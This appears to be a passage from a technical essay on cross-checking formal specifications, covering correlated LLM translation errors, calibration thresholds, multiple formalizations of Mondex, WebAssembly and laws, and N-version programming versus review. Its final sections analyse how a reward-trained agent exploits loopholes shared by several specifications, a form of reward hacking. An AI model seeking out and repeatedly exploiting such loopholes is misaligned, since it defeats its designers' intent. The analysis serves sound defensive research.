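The reliability of consensus depends on how often two wrong translations match, since wrong translations that differ lower the score. The best measurements come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options,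 they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave matching wrong answers more often, but models from different companies could also share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to match more when they were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which stronger models had failures that were more distinct from those of other models. The two findings may both be right, because Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer a model gives, while Nogueira and colleagues measured which tests a program fails. Neither study used formal specifications, so it is unknown which pattern would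 hold for them.

The percentages from multiple-choice questions don't apply to specifications either. A multiple-choice question has a few wrong answers, written to be tempting, while a requirement has endless possible wrong formulas, so accidental matches should be rarer. But the LTL surveys showed that people's wrong formulas cluster heavily, and models learned from text that people wrote, so their errors may cluster too.

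*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law, and when several were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If someone had investigated every disagreement and always found the right answer, errors could have remained only on the 1.6 percent of questions that every model got wrong. This would have required investigating every question on which even one model dissented.

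In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000. On some of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on others their answers varied. Comparing the models' answers would have missed only the errors on which they all agreed.

### What a high consensus score measures

Ten translations may be identical because the sentence is clear and the formula is right. They may also be identical because many models learned the same habit from the same textbooks, papers and web pages, such as always translating "until" as U. Or one model that strongly favours a particular formula may have produced all ten.

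Repeated sampling can't separate these cases. If a model produces the same wrong formula nine times in ten, five samples will all contain it 59 percent of the time, and a thousand samples will give a score close to 0.9. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces that formula, but no new information about what the client meant. They are useful for finding sentences for which the model produces no single formula consistently, and Wang and colleagues found that its output for those is usually wrong.

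Comparing translations from different vendors' models can expose a habit peculiar to one model. The organizer should then count models rather than samples, because otherwise a model that supplied eight of ten translations will outvote two others that supplied one each. The comparison still won't expose a habit that all the models share.

Checking a formula by translating it back into English has a similar weakness. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model formalize a sentence, translate the formula back into English and formalize the result again. They treat agreement between the two formulas as evidence that the translation is faithful. But suppose the client doesn't require anyone to press reset, and the model writes "still U reset", which does require it. The model may translate this back as "the robot stays still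 until someone resets it", and then write "still U reset" again. The two formulas agree, and the English matches the original sentence even though the formula is wrong, because "until" doesn't specify whether the reset must happen.

The same thing can happen when a model judges the result. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates rules for AI agents into logic and compares the translated rules' decisions with those of a language-model judge. The translator and the judge are the same model, so the paper describes the comparison as a measure of consistency with the model's own interpretation.

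Some methods replace or supplement the vote with an analysis of the sentence. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence in first-order logic, and certifies a model's formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. This could catch a mistake that every model makes. However, the certificate depends on the quality of the derived readings, and the formula may match an acceptable reading that the client did not intend. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps the different readings as separate formulas, each with a plausibility score. For a cross-check, this is better than choosing the most popular reading, because the coordinator can search for a trace that satisfies one reading but not another and show it to the client.

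A consensus score also doesn't show whether the source text leaves out a case. If the text doesn't mention the railway crossing, ten models may all produce the usual formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists overfitting to common cases among the typical errors of language models, along with misusing the formal language and leaving out part of the sentence. Models are trained on accounts of far more accidents than any one engineer has read about, so they may well be useful for listing hazards, but an organizer has to ask for that list separately.

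### Calibrating the score

To find out what a score of 0.8 or 1 is worth, an organizer can run the same system on requirements whose correct formulas are already known. Wang and colleagues use a rule that turns the results into a threshold. Let *n* be the number of known requirements, and let *e* be the number that the system would both accept and get wrong at a certain threshold. The organizer chooses the lowest threshold for which

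(*e* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of requirements that end in an accepted but wrong formula. With 199 known requirements and α = 5 percent, the system may accept up to nine wrong formulas. If it accepts twelve even when it demands unanimity, no threshold is good enough, and it has to abstain on everything. Too few known requirements have the same effect. With ten, the left side is 1/11 even if there are no errors, so the rule can't support any limit below 9 percent.

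The rule limits errors as a share of all requirements, including those on which the system abstains. A system that accepts 30 of the 199 formulas and gets nine of them wrong satisfies the 5 percent limit, although 30 percent of what it accepts is wrong. Someone using an accepted formula needs to know the error rate among accepted formulas, so the organizer should report both figures. If the system accepts 60 formulas and all are right, the true error rate among accepted formulas could still be almost 5 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance that all 60 would be right.

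These guarantees hold on average, and only if the new requirements resemble the known ones. Published benchmarks are a risky source of known requirements because models may have seen the answers in training. Requirements from the client's earlier projects are better if someone has checked the formulas carefully. The known requirements should cover a similar range of difficulty to the new ones. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 LTL formulas and found that every model became less accurate as formulas grew longer or had more deeply nested temporal operators. A threshold that works for short sentences may therefore be far too lenient for long ones.

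It also makes sense to include sentences that commonly mislead people, such as those with "exactly once", or with "until" when the event may never happen. If several vendors' models agree on the wrong formula for one of these, the organizer has found a shared error and can send every similar sentence to a person, whatever its score. The calibration has to be repeated whenever a vendor changes its model, because the new version may make different errors.

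## What was found when separate groups formalized the same standard or law

People have also formalized published standards and laws more than once, and they often found errors in the process. Formalizing a text even once exposes many mistakes, because whoever formalizes it has to decide what each sentence means, and a proof will fail if the rules don't fit together. Only the errors found because two versions disagreed can therefore be credited to redundancy.

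### Eight versions of an electronic purse

Mondex is a smart card that holds electronic money and can pay it to another card. A consortium led by the British bank NatWest developed it in the 1990s. The software company Logica and the University of Oxford specified the system in Z, a formal specification language, and proved by hand that it had the required security properties. According to George and Haxthausen, who later formalized Mondex themselves, this work achieved the highest security level granted under the ITSEC evaluation scheme.

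In 2006, eight research groups began to mechanize Mondex, that is, to write it in a form that software can process and check. The Verified Software Repository's *GC6* describes this as a year-long pilot project to show how research groups can collaborate and compete. The groups used different formalisms, including Alloy, Event-B, RAISE and Z itself.

Few cross-checks could use so many notations. But the groups started from the original formal specification, which was public, rather than from a requirement in ordinary language. The organizers challenged everyone to verify a key property of the card. If Logica and Oxford had misunderstood what the bank wanted, all eight groups could have copied the misunderstanding.

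A group at the University of Augsburg first followed the original approach, using the KIV verification system. This one group and tool were enough to find small errors in the hand-written proofs, despite their enormous detail, and in the general theory behind them. *The Mondex Challenge* (Schellhorn, Grandy and colleagues) reported these errors, and *Verification of Mondex Electronic Purses with KIV* (Haneberg, Schellhorn and colleagues, 2006) reported the same after the group verified the full case study.

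The Augsburg group then developed a second proof in a different style, using abstract state machines. Schellhorn writes in *ASM Refinement Preserving Invariants* that this led them to discover a weakness in the protocol, which required a small change. The discovery supports using a second method more than using a second author, because the same group produced both proofs and Schellhorn attributes the discovery to the work with state machines, not to a disagreement between the two. The group might also have found the weakness if it had started with that method.

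In *An Incremental Development of the Mondex System in Event-B*, Butler and Yadav began with a much simpler model. Its only variables are the set of purses, their balances and the money lost, and a transfer takes a single step. The next model breaks the transfer into smaller steps. A fresh model like this should be more useful for a cross-check than a close translation because it copies less from the original.

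### One mechanization at a time

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that all the major web browsers can run. Its standard gives the rules in English and again in formal notation, so someone who mechanizes it has much less to interpret than the author of a robot specification. Typing rules determine whether a browser should accept a program, and execution rules determine what the program does at each step. The designers claimed that an accepted program never gets stuck, meaning that at any point it has finished, has stopped with a proper error, or has a next step to take.

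Nobody had published a proof of this claim when Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, set out to prove it in Isabelle. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The claim turned out to be false for the draft standard, and Watt, in *Mechanising WebAssembly*, calls the counterexample trivial. The most significant errors were:

- An error such as division by zero should end the whole program, but under the draft rules the program could get stuck before it ended.
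- A "return" instruction could appear outside any function and still pass the type check.
- Wasm programs can call functions supplied by the browser. Such a function could obey every condition in the standard and still crash an accepted program.

The standard's authors corrected all three, and rewrote the whole section on browser functions to fix the last one.

Watt needed only one mechanization to find these errors. The standard already contained some redundancy, because its typing rules and execution rules describe the same programs in different ways, so a failed proof can show that they conflict. Someone writing a robot specification alone can do something similar by separately writing down what the formulas should guarantee and checking that the formulas imply it.

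*Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, by Watt, Rao and colleagues, describes two versions that were not independent. One team produced both, in the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq, and the Coq version closely follows the structure of the Isabelle one. Rao (2025), in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, explains that the first Coq draft was a port of Watt's definitions. If Watt had misread a rule, the port could have carried the mistake over. The Coq version did cover parts of the standard that the Isabelle one left out, such as arithmetic, but Watt and colleagues don't report that comparing the two revealed any error.

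Rao later extended the Coq version to Wasm 2.0 and found five errors in the official standard. One rule, taken literally, rejected every program that used a certain method to fill its table of functions at startup. Another definition treated a program's memory as fixed in size, although Wasm has an instruction to enlarge it. An independent contributor found the table error at about the same time, but that is weak evidence of how many harder-to-find errors a second mechanization would have exposed.

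Together, Watt and Rao describe eight errors in the standard found through a single mechanization, and none found by comparing two. Nobody seems to have compared separately written versions of the standard, so this doesn't show that comparison is ineffective. Projects that did make such a comparison, like Ramamoorthy's, are rare. Measuring the benefit would require each author to finish their own proofs and tests before the comparison, and someone to log how each error was found. If the authors find 12 errors on their own and the comparison exposes three more, only those three count as a benefit of redundancy.

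### A shared mistake that passed a proof

Rao also describes a mistake that shows how two formal versions can agree and both be wrong. The Coq mechanization contains the typing rules and a separate type checker, a program that accepts or rejects other programs. Rao proved that the checker agrees with the rules for every possible program, which is as thorough as a comparison can be.

The mistake involved br_table, an instruction that jumps to one of several places in a program. In Wasm 1.0, all these places had to take the same types of value. Wasm 2.0 lets them take different types, as long as each can accept the values it receives. When Rao updated the mechanization, both the rule and the checker still required a single common type. The proof succeeded because the checker matched the rule, even though the rule was wrong.

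The official test suite, a large collection of small programs with their expected results, exposed the mistake. It also showed that Rao had missed two of the places where function references can occur. The standard requires collecting every function reference in certain parts of a program but does not list those places. The proofs had not revealed this omission either.

Rao warns that a proof can succeed when the definitions and the program share an error, and that this is especially likely when the same group writes both, since they will probably misinterpret the standard the same way each time. The official tests helped because they did not depend on Rao's reading of the standard. These two errors therefore count as found through disagreement, though they were in Rao's mechanization and not in the standard. They also suggest that a second author doesn't always have to write a complete specification.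 A good set of examples with verdicts, like the supervisor's table for the robot, can expose a mistake that a complete but dependent second version would repeat.

Other Wasm researchers are moving towards a single source for the standard. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) presents a language in which people write the standard once, and software then generates the English text, the formal rules and a program that can run Wasm code. The generated program passed all 23,778 applicable tests in the official suite. Generating all three from one source should prevent the inconsistencies that arise when people write each by hand. But any error in the source will appear in all three, so finding it will depend on proofs and independently written tests.

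### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Laws leave much more to interpretation than the Wasm standard does. Lisa Shay, John Nelson, Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti studied this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The experiment used a speed limit, which looks about as simple as a law can be.

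According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Working separately, 52 programmers then each wrote a program that counted the speeding violations and issued mock tickets. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes one reason the programs disagreed. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether a continuous stretch of speeding was a single offence. Suppose a car stays above the limit for two minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second. A program that counts each reading will issue 120 tickets, and a program that counts the whole stretch as one offence will issue a single ticket. A third, written by someone who thinks the police ignore slight speeding, might issue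 none.

None of these programmers has necessarily made a mistake. The law doesn't settle the question, which seldom comes up in manual enforcement because an officer with a speed gun can't track a car continuously. Programmers fill the gap in different ways, so comparing their programs works well here. But the experiment can't show how many errors the programmers shared, because that requires knowing the right number of tickets.

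Comparing only the number of tickets could also hide disagreements, because two programs might each issue four tickets but for different parts of the journey. Comparing their output ticket by ticket would be better.

### Three encodings of the Copyright Act

Legal errors in Australia's automated "robodebt" system led the government to wrongly claim hundreds of thousands of welfare debts and resulted in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) cites this case and describes an experiment on how separate people encode the same law.

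Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a formal language for rules, exceptions and obligations. In the first week, they separately encoded four sections about fair dealing, which allow people to use copyrighted work for purposes such as study or parody. They had up to seven and a half hours and could not communicate. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the main terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

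Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of terms or rules they shared by the average number per encoding. They then cleaned up the encodings, for instance by putting terms in the same tense and removing words like "the", and measured again. The table shows the averages for the three pairs of coders.

| What matched | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
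|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 17% | 39% |

The measure compares wording and counts equivalent rules as different, so the zero doesn't mean that the coders disagreed about everything. One coder might write "if A or B, then C", while another writes two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The coders also split the law up differently, defining 60, 47 and 106 terms for the same four sections. Witt and colleagues don't report searching for situations in which the encodings lead to different legal results, so it is unclear how often the encodings conflicted.

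The increase in the second week is also hard to interpret. Witt and colleagues warn against comparing the two weeks directly, because there were only three coders and they encoded different sections each week. Agreeing on terms also settles part of the interpretation in advance, as a glossary does. The coders were not fully independent even in the first week, because they had already worked together on a larger encoding project and followed its conventions.

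Some of the differences affected the meaning. One section lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded these matters as obligations, as "shall" requires, but the third encoded them as plain statements. Comparing the encodings would expose this mistake, and in this case the majority was right.

The same rules also differ in a way that Witt and colleagues don't discuss. Only one coder's rule includes the fifth matter, how substantial the copied part is. The other two coders may have covered it in a separate rule. If they didn't, a majority vote would have removed it from the encoded law.

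Such disagreements are harder to settle in law, because there is no client to ask. Only the courts can give a final ruling on what an Australian statute means. They can't advise coders in advance, because they can rule only when there is an actual right, duty or liability to decide.

Earlier court cases sometimes help resolve differences between coders. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another separated research from study. Witt and colleagues prefer the second version because a court had once considered the two separately. For vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgement", the coders added a note that a person must interpret them. A cross-check of a law may therefore produce a list of open questions as well as a corrected specification.

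A later paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* by Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi, proposes a methodology intended to improve how legislation is encoded and compares its results with those of an earlier experiment. A common method should make it easier for a team to divide up a long law and fit the parts together, but it could also lead coders to make the same mistakes, which a cross-check would then miss.

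## Several authors or one carefully reviewed specification

A project that can afford a second author could instead spend the money on reviewing the first author's text. If one version of the robot's specification takes 40 hours to write, a second will take about as long, and somebody then has to compare the two and settle the disagreements. Reviewers could use all those hours to look for mistakes in the existing version, so a second author makes sense only if comparison would expose more errors than the extra review.

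A second version of a program doubles some costs but not others. Littlewood and colleagues, in their 2001 review, note that the project pays for coding twice, but that testing the versions against each other may be cheaper than testing each one separately. The teams share one set of requirements, which takes more work because ambiguities would make the versions disagree. Coordination and delays add further costs.

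The same review cites an experiment in which a two-version system masked about 70 percent of the failures that its main version would have had alone. If the second version doubled the cost, the gain was modest, but it may still have been better than spending twice as much on a single version, which might not even halve its failures. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. In records from some large IBM systems, a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

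Reviews of specifications probably follow a similar pattern. A reviewer may spot a missing G within minutes, but reviewers can miss a plausible misreading of the client's sentence even after many readings.

### A majority of three or a pair that stops

Bishop compares two ways of using extra versions. Let *p* be the probability that a version has no faults, and assume that one version's faults don't make another's more likely. A majority vote among three is safe if at least two of them have no faults. A pair that stops whenever its members disagree is safe if at least one has no faults. The probabilities are:

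- for the three, *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)
- for the pair, 1 − (1 − *p*)²

| One version is fault-free | Majority of three is safe | Pair that stops is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The pair does better with one version fewer. When *p* is below 0.5, voting is even worse than using a single version. Only six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed, so *p* was about 0.22. Three such programs would include a fault-free majority 12.6 percent of the time, while a pair would include at least one fault-free program about 40 percent of the time. (These figures are pessimistic, because faulty versions can still outvote or expose each other if their faults are different.)

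A cross-check works like the pair, except that a disagreement leads to a question to the client instead of a shutdown. For a specification, it makes more sense to let *p* be the probability of getting one requirement right. Suppose two authors each get each of 100 requirements right 99 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both specifications will contain at least one error about 40 percent of the time, but comparison can miss an error only if both authors get the same requirement wrong, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the specification is about 1 percent.

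This is too optimistic if some requirements are harder than others. If all the errors fall in ten hard requirements, which each author gets right 90 percent of the time, average accuracy is still 99 percent. But the probability that the authors share an error is nearly 10 percent.

The formulas use the same *p* for every option, so they don't show how best to spend a fixed budget either. Bishop notes that a single version would also improve if it received the extra resources. To match the pair, those resources would have to reduce the single author's error rate from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)², a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). The careful author would have to make half as many errors as ordinary authors who are right half the time, or a tenth as many if ordinary authors are right 90 percent of the time. So if errors were independent, a second author would be worth more when the authors were already good.

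### Hatton's case for several versions

In 1997, Les Hatton accepted that separately written versions of a program share faults, but argued that three versions of ordinary quality, combined by voting, would still be more reliable than one state-of-the-art version that took the same effort. He thought the advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, point out that this depends on the assumption that voting reduces failures by a larger factor as single versions improve, even if that factor grows more slowly than independence would predict. They checked that assumption against data from two experiments.

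Across all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs, an average group of three failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable programs one by one to imitate a better development process. The improvement factor fell to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. The trend is uneven but broadly supports Hatton's argument.

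NASA's experiment with twenty programs suggests the opposite. The organizers tested the programs under six conditions with different sensor failures. In the two conditions where single programs failed most often, on 0.6 and 2.9 percent of inputs, voting reduced failures by factors of 64 and 12. In the other four, where single programs failed on less than 0.05 percent of inputs, voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2 to 5.

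Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their preliminary modelling suggested that the dependence between versions could either rise or fall as the versions improved, and they concluded that Hatton's claim could not be trusted as a general rule. If three versions cost three times as much as one, a single version is the better use of the budget only if tripling the effort on it improves reliability by more than the voting factor. Extra testing might well beat a factor of 2, but a factor of 47 would be very hard to match.

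In 2001, Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he asked whether to spend a finite development budget on one reliable implementation or on three whose outputs are put to a vote, and he almost always preferred the single implementation.

Hatton and Sha both considered versions that vote while the system runs. In a cross-check, one correct author is enough to expose an error, so their answers don't settle whether to use several authors or one carefully reviewed specification.

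### Comparison as a way to find faults

Back-to-back testing is a closer parallel. It exposed 31 of 33 faults in the re-run of the Project on Diverse Software. Of the two it missed, one was a small calculation error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault at all.

Cross-checking found only 18 of 27 faults in one study that relied on a majority vote and 123 of 270 in the other, but Bishop reports that it did as well as the alternatives in both. In the first study, which used the missile-launch programs, the other methods also found 18 faults but took more labour.

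This result favors comparison, but the saving is in designing tests. A project that would otherwise write one version still has to pay for the others. The studies also provide little evidence about how a second author would compare with a reviewer reading a formula, because formulas and programs contain different kinds of mistakes.

### Several teams reviewing one text

N-fold inspection falls between these two approaches. The project has one specification, but several teams review it separately, and a moderator merges their lists of faults and removes duplicates. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, described a pilot study on requirements documents and judged the method cost-effective and perhaps suitable for mission-critical systems.

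Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine teams a 22-page document that described a railway traffic control system and contained 99 planted faults. A team of three found about 35 percent of the faults, and the nine teams together found 78 percent.

If all the faults had been equally easy to find and the teams' misses independent, nine teams would have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or 98 percent, of them and missed 2 percent. They actually missed about ten times as many. Reviewers evidently share blind spots, much as authors do. Nine teams, with nine times as many people as one, found little more than twice as many faults.

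It isn't clear how much of the gain came from keeping the teams apart and how much from adding people. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied the two separately in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. Over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, they randomly assigned professional developers to 88 inspections of compiler code. Teams of two found as many defects as teams of four, and single reviewers found fewer. Splitting a team of four into two pairs, or a pair into two individuals, didn't change how many defects they found.

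Duplicated effort doesn't explain this, because separate teams hardly ever found the same defect. Porter and colleagues suggest that better techniques for finding defects may matter more than how reviewers are organized. For a specification, one such technique might be having reviewers judge traces instead of reading formulas.

Reviewers are also at a disadvantage because they see the author's answer. The formula "still U reset" looks so much like "stays still until a person resets it" that a reviewer may approve it without asking whether the reset has to happen. A second author has to choose an operator, and might choose W. N-fold inspection repeats the search for mistakes without making anyone repeat the author's choices.

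### A break-even calculation

Suppose the first author's specification contains 12 errors. In the earlier example with a thousand situations, a second author exposed 58 percent of the first author's errors, which would be about 7 here. Suppose also that:

- writing the second version takes 40 hours;
- 7 more disagreements come from the second author's own errors;
- another 16 come from harmless differences;
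- each of these 30 disagreements takes half an hour to settle.

The cross-check takes 40 + 30 × 0.5 = 55 hours and exposes 7 errors, or one every 7.9 hours. Review is the better choice if reviewers would find more than 7 errors in the same 55 hours.

In general, if *e* is the number of errors exposed in the first version, *W* the hours spent writing the second, *n* the number of disagreements and *t* the hours needed to settle each one, the break-even yield per hour is

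*e* / (*W* + *n* × *t*)

The table shows how it changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Hours | Errors exposed | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 55 | 7 | One error every 7.9 hours |
| No harmless differences | 47 | 7 | One every 6.7 hours |
| 60 harmless differences | 77 | 7 | One every 11 hours |
| Second version costs nothing to write | 15 | 7 | One every 2.1 hours |

The last row approximates a version written by a language model, which costs very little, as Ron and colleagues point out for programs. Nearly all the cost then comes from settling disagreements. But a model's version may expose fewer than 7 errors and add more harmless differences.

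Porter and colleagues provide a rough comparison for the review rate. Their inspections took a median of 22 person-hours and found a median of 12 defects per 1,000 lines of code, or about one defect every 1.8 person-hours. That time includes dealing with false alarms. Only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers noted while preparing were true defects, and most of the others were matters of style or not problems at all.

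At that rate, reviewers would find all 12 errors in the robot's specification in 22 hours, which is hard to believe. The number of errors they find early on is a poor guide to how many they would find in 55 hours. Suppose reviewers find 5 errors in the first 10 hours, then no more because they have misread the requirement the same way the author did. They started at four times the break-even rate, but after 55 hours they have found fewer errors than a second author would have exposed.

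It may be best to review first and hire a second author later. In the example behind the 58 percent, about a sixth of an author's errors are individual slips, and the rest are in situations that half of all authors get wrong. If a short review removes the two slips among the 12 errors, the second author will expose about 5 of the remaining 10, in 54 hours. The break-even rate is then one error every 11 hours, so further review is worthwhile until its expected yield falls below that. The second author should not be one of the reviewers, who will have seen the first version.

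### When each option is better

Review is a better use of time than writing a second specification if the draft still has many obvious mistakes, if no program can compare the specifications, or if nobody is available to settle the disagreements. It is also safer than hiring a second author who barely knows the notation, since comparing the two versions would then produce many disagreements but reveal few errors in the first.

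A second author becomes more attractive once reviewers find little, especially if the source text is easy to misread and the client has time to answer questions. The break-even calculation uses averages, so it leaves out another benefit. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against an unusually unreliable version, since software quality varies so much. A team that hires one author cannot know whether that author misunderstands U. A team that could not tolerate a very bad specification may reasonably pay for a second author even if review would find slightly more errors on average.

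The second version can be partial. For the robot, a second author could write only the alarm rule and the other requirements where an error might injure someone. If those make up a quarter of the specification and a quarter of the disagreements, writing and comparing them takes about 14 hours. That leaves 41 of the original 55 hours for review.

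## Several specifications under an agent that optimizes

So far, an error that cross-checking misses has mattered only in proportion to how often the affected situations occur. In the example with a thousand situations, two authors are both wrong about a random situation 0.25 percent of the time, so a system that met situations by chance would run into a shared error about once in 400 situations. A learning agent doesn't meet situations by chance, because training makes it repeat whatever scored well. If a robot earns reward for deliveries and both authors wrongly allow it to move in some situation, the robot will score higher by getting into that situation as often as it can.

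### When the agent chooses the situation

Suppose the agent can find and reach all ten hard situations, each wrong verdict there lets it score higher, and an author's errors in different situations are independent. Two authors are both wrong about a particular hard situation with probability 0.25, so the probability that they share no errors across all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. The chance of at least one loophole is therefore about 94 percent. For *N* authors, it is 1 − (1 − 0.5^*N*)¹⁰.

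| Authors | All wrong about a random situation | All wrong about at least one hard situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |

One loophole is enough, because the agent can return to it repeatedly. If every author gets the same situation wrong, the last column becomes 100 percent however many authors there are.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the agent has only a one in ten chance of finding and reaching each hard situation, the figure for two authors falls from 94 to 22 percent. But a more capable agent may find situations that a weaker one missed, so a specification that worked well for years can fail when somebody upgrades the agent. The shared errors also have to allow too much. If authors tend to allow too much in only five of the ten situations, and to forbid too much in the rest,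 the figure is 76 percent.

Independence between situations matters even more. If a single misreading causes all ten errors, two authors share it 25 percent of the time and five authors 3 percent of the time. Two authors share 2.5 errors on average whether the errors are independent or all come from one misreading, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from an optimizing agent, which needs only one shared error.

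### Rules for combining specifications

If a program can compare the specifications completely and the client settles every disagreement, only one specification is left, so there is nothing to combine. A rule for combining them is useful when there are too many disagreements to settle, or when the specifications give scores that nobody can compare exhaustively.

Suppose three authors score two runs of the robot, where a positive score means the run is acceptable and better than doing nothing. The third author is wrong about both runs.

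| Run | Scores | Lowest | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives off before anyone has reset it (bad) | −5, −5, 25 | −5 | 5 | Reject |
| The robot clears the railway crossing, then stops (good) | 6, 6, −3 | −3 | 3 | Accept |

Requiring every author to accept a run blocks the bad run, because an author who mistakenly allows too much cannot approve it alone. It also blocks the good run, because any one author can reject useful behaviour by mistake. The combined specification may even be impossible to satisfy, for instance if one author requires the robot to stay on the crossing and another requires it to leave.

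Taking the lowest score has the same strengths and weaknesses, but it still ranks the runs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this method protects against overestimates as long as at least one score is not too high. The specifications must all use the same scale. If one score runs from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, the first will nearly always be the lowest.

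Averaging three scores cuts one author's error to a third, which is enough when the error is small. But the agent can look for runs where the error is large, and here the average ranks the bad run above the good one. Averaging blocks useful behaviour only if one author scores it very low or several score it somewhat low.

A majority vote overrides any single author's error, whatever its direction or size, and gets both runs right. It fails when two authors share an error. In the ten hard situations, a majority of three is wrong half the time, so an agent has a 99.9 percent chance of finding a loophole, the same as with one author. If all three must accept, the chance falls to 74 percent.

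Suppose each of three authors wrongly allows 10 percent of bad runs and wrongly forbids 10 percent of good ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring all three specifications to accept a run lets through 0.1 percent of the bad runs but blocks 27 percent of the good ones. A majority vote gets 2.8 percent of each wrong. Requiring all three makes sense if inaction is harmless, as it usually is for a robot in a corridor, but inaction on the crossing could cause an accident.

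### Rewards that experts wrote separately

Nobody seems to have trained an agent on several people's separately written formulas and counted the loopholes the formulas shared. The closest evidence is about reward functions, which give an agent a score at each step. The agent tries to maximize its total score. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each design a reward function for the same small game. The agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

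Each person wrote a reward by choosing just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led an optimal agent to do the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. If two of these people were picked at random, both would have a faulty reward 2 percent of the time with neighbouring corners and 28 percent of the time with opposite corners. This calculation ignores that 12 of them worked on a larger grid.

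Many of the faults had the same cause. Most participants ranked the four states from worst to best and gave them numbers in that order, forgetting that the agent adds up its reward over time. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. The agent's best strategy was then to stay at the water and keep drinking. Two faulty rewards may lead to different behaviour, but several people who make this mistake could easily produce agents that never eat. Like the people with misconceptions about U, the participants had learned the formal language but misunderstood how what they wrote would be interpreted.

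Designers usually catch such faults by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This removes faults that show up in the designer's test environments, so designers who test in the same environments will probably be left with similar faults.

Choosing which environments to add is hard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that looks for environments likely to expose a faulty reward. With a simulated designer, it worked better than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one revealing case, the autonomous car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

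*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards into a probability distribution over what the designer wants. Because the same person writes every reward, a designer who thinks that rewards rank states can make the same mistake every time.

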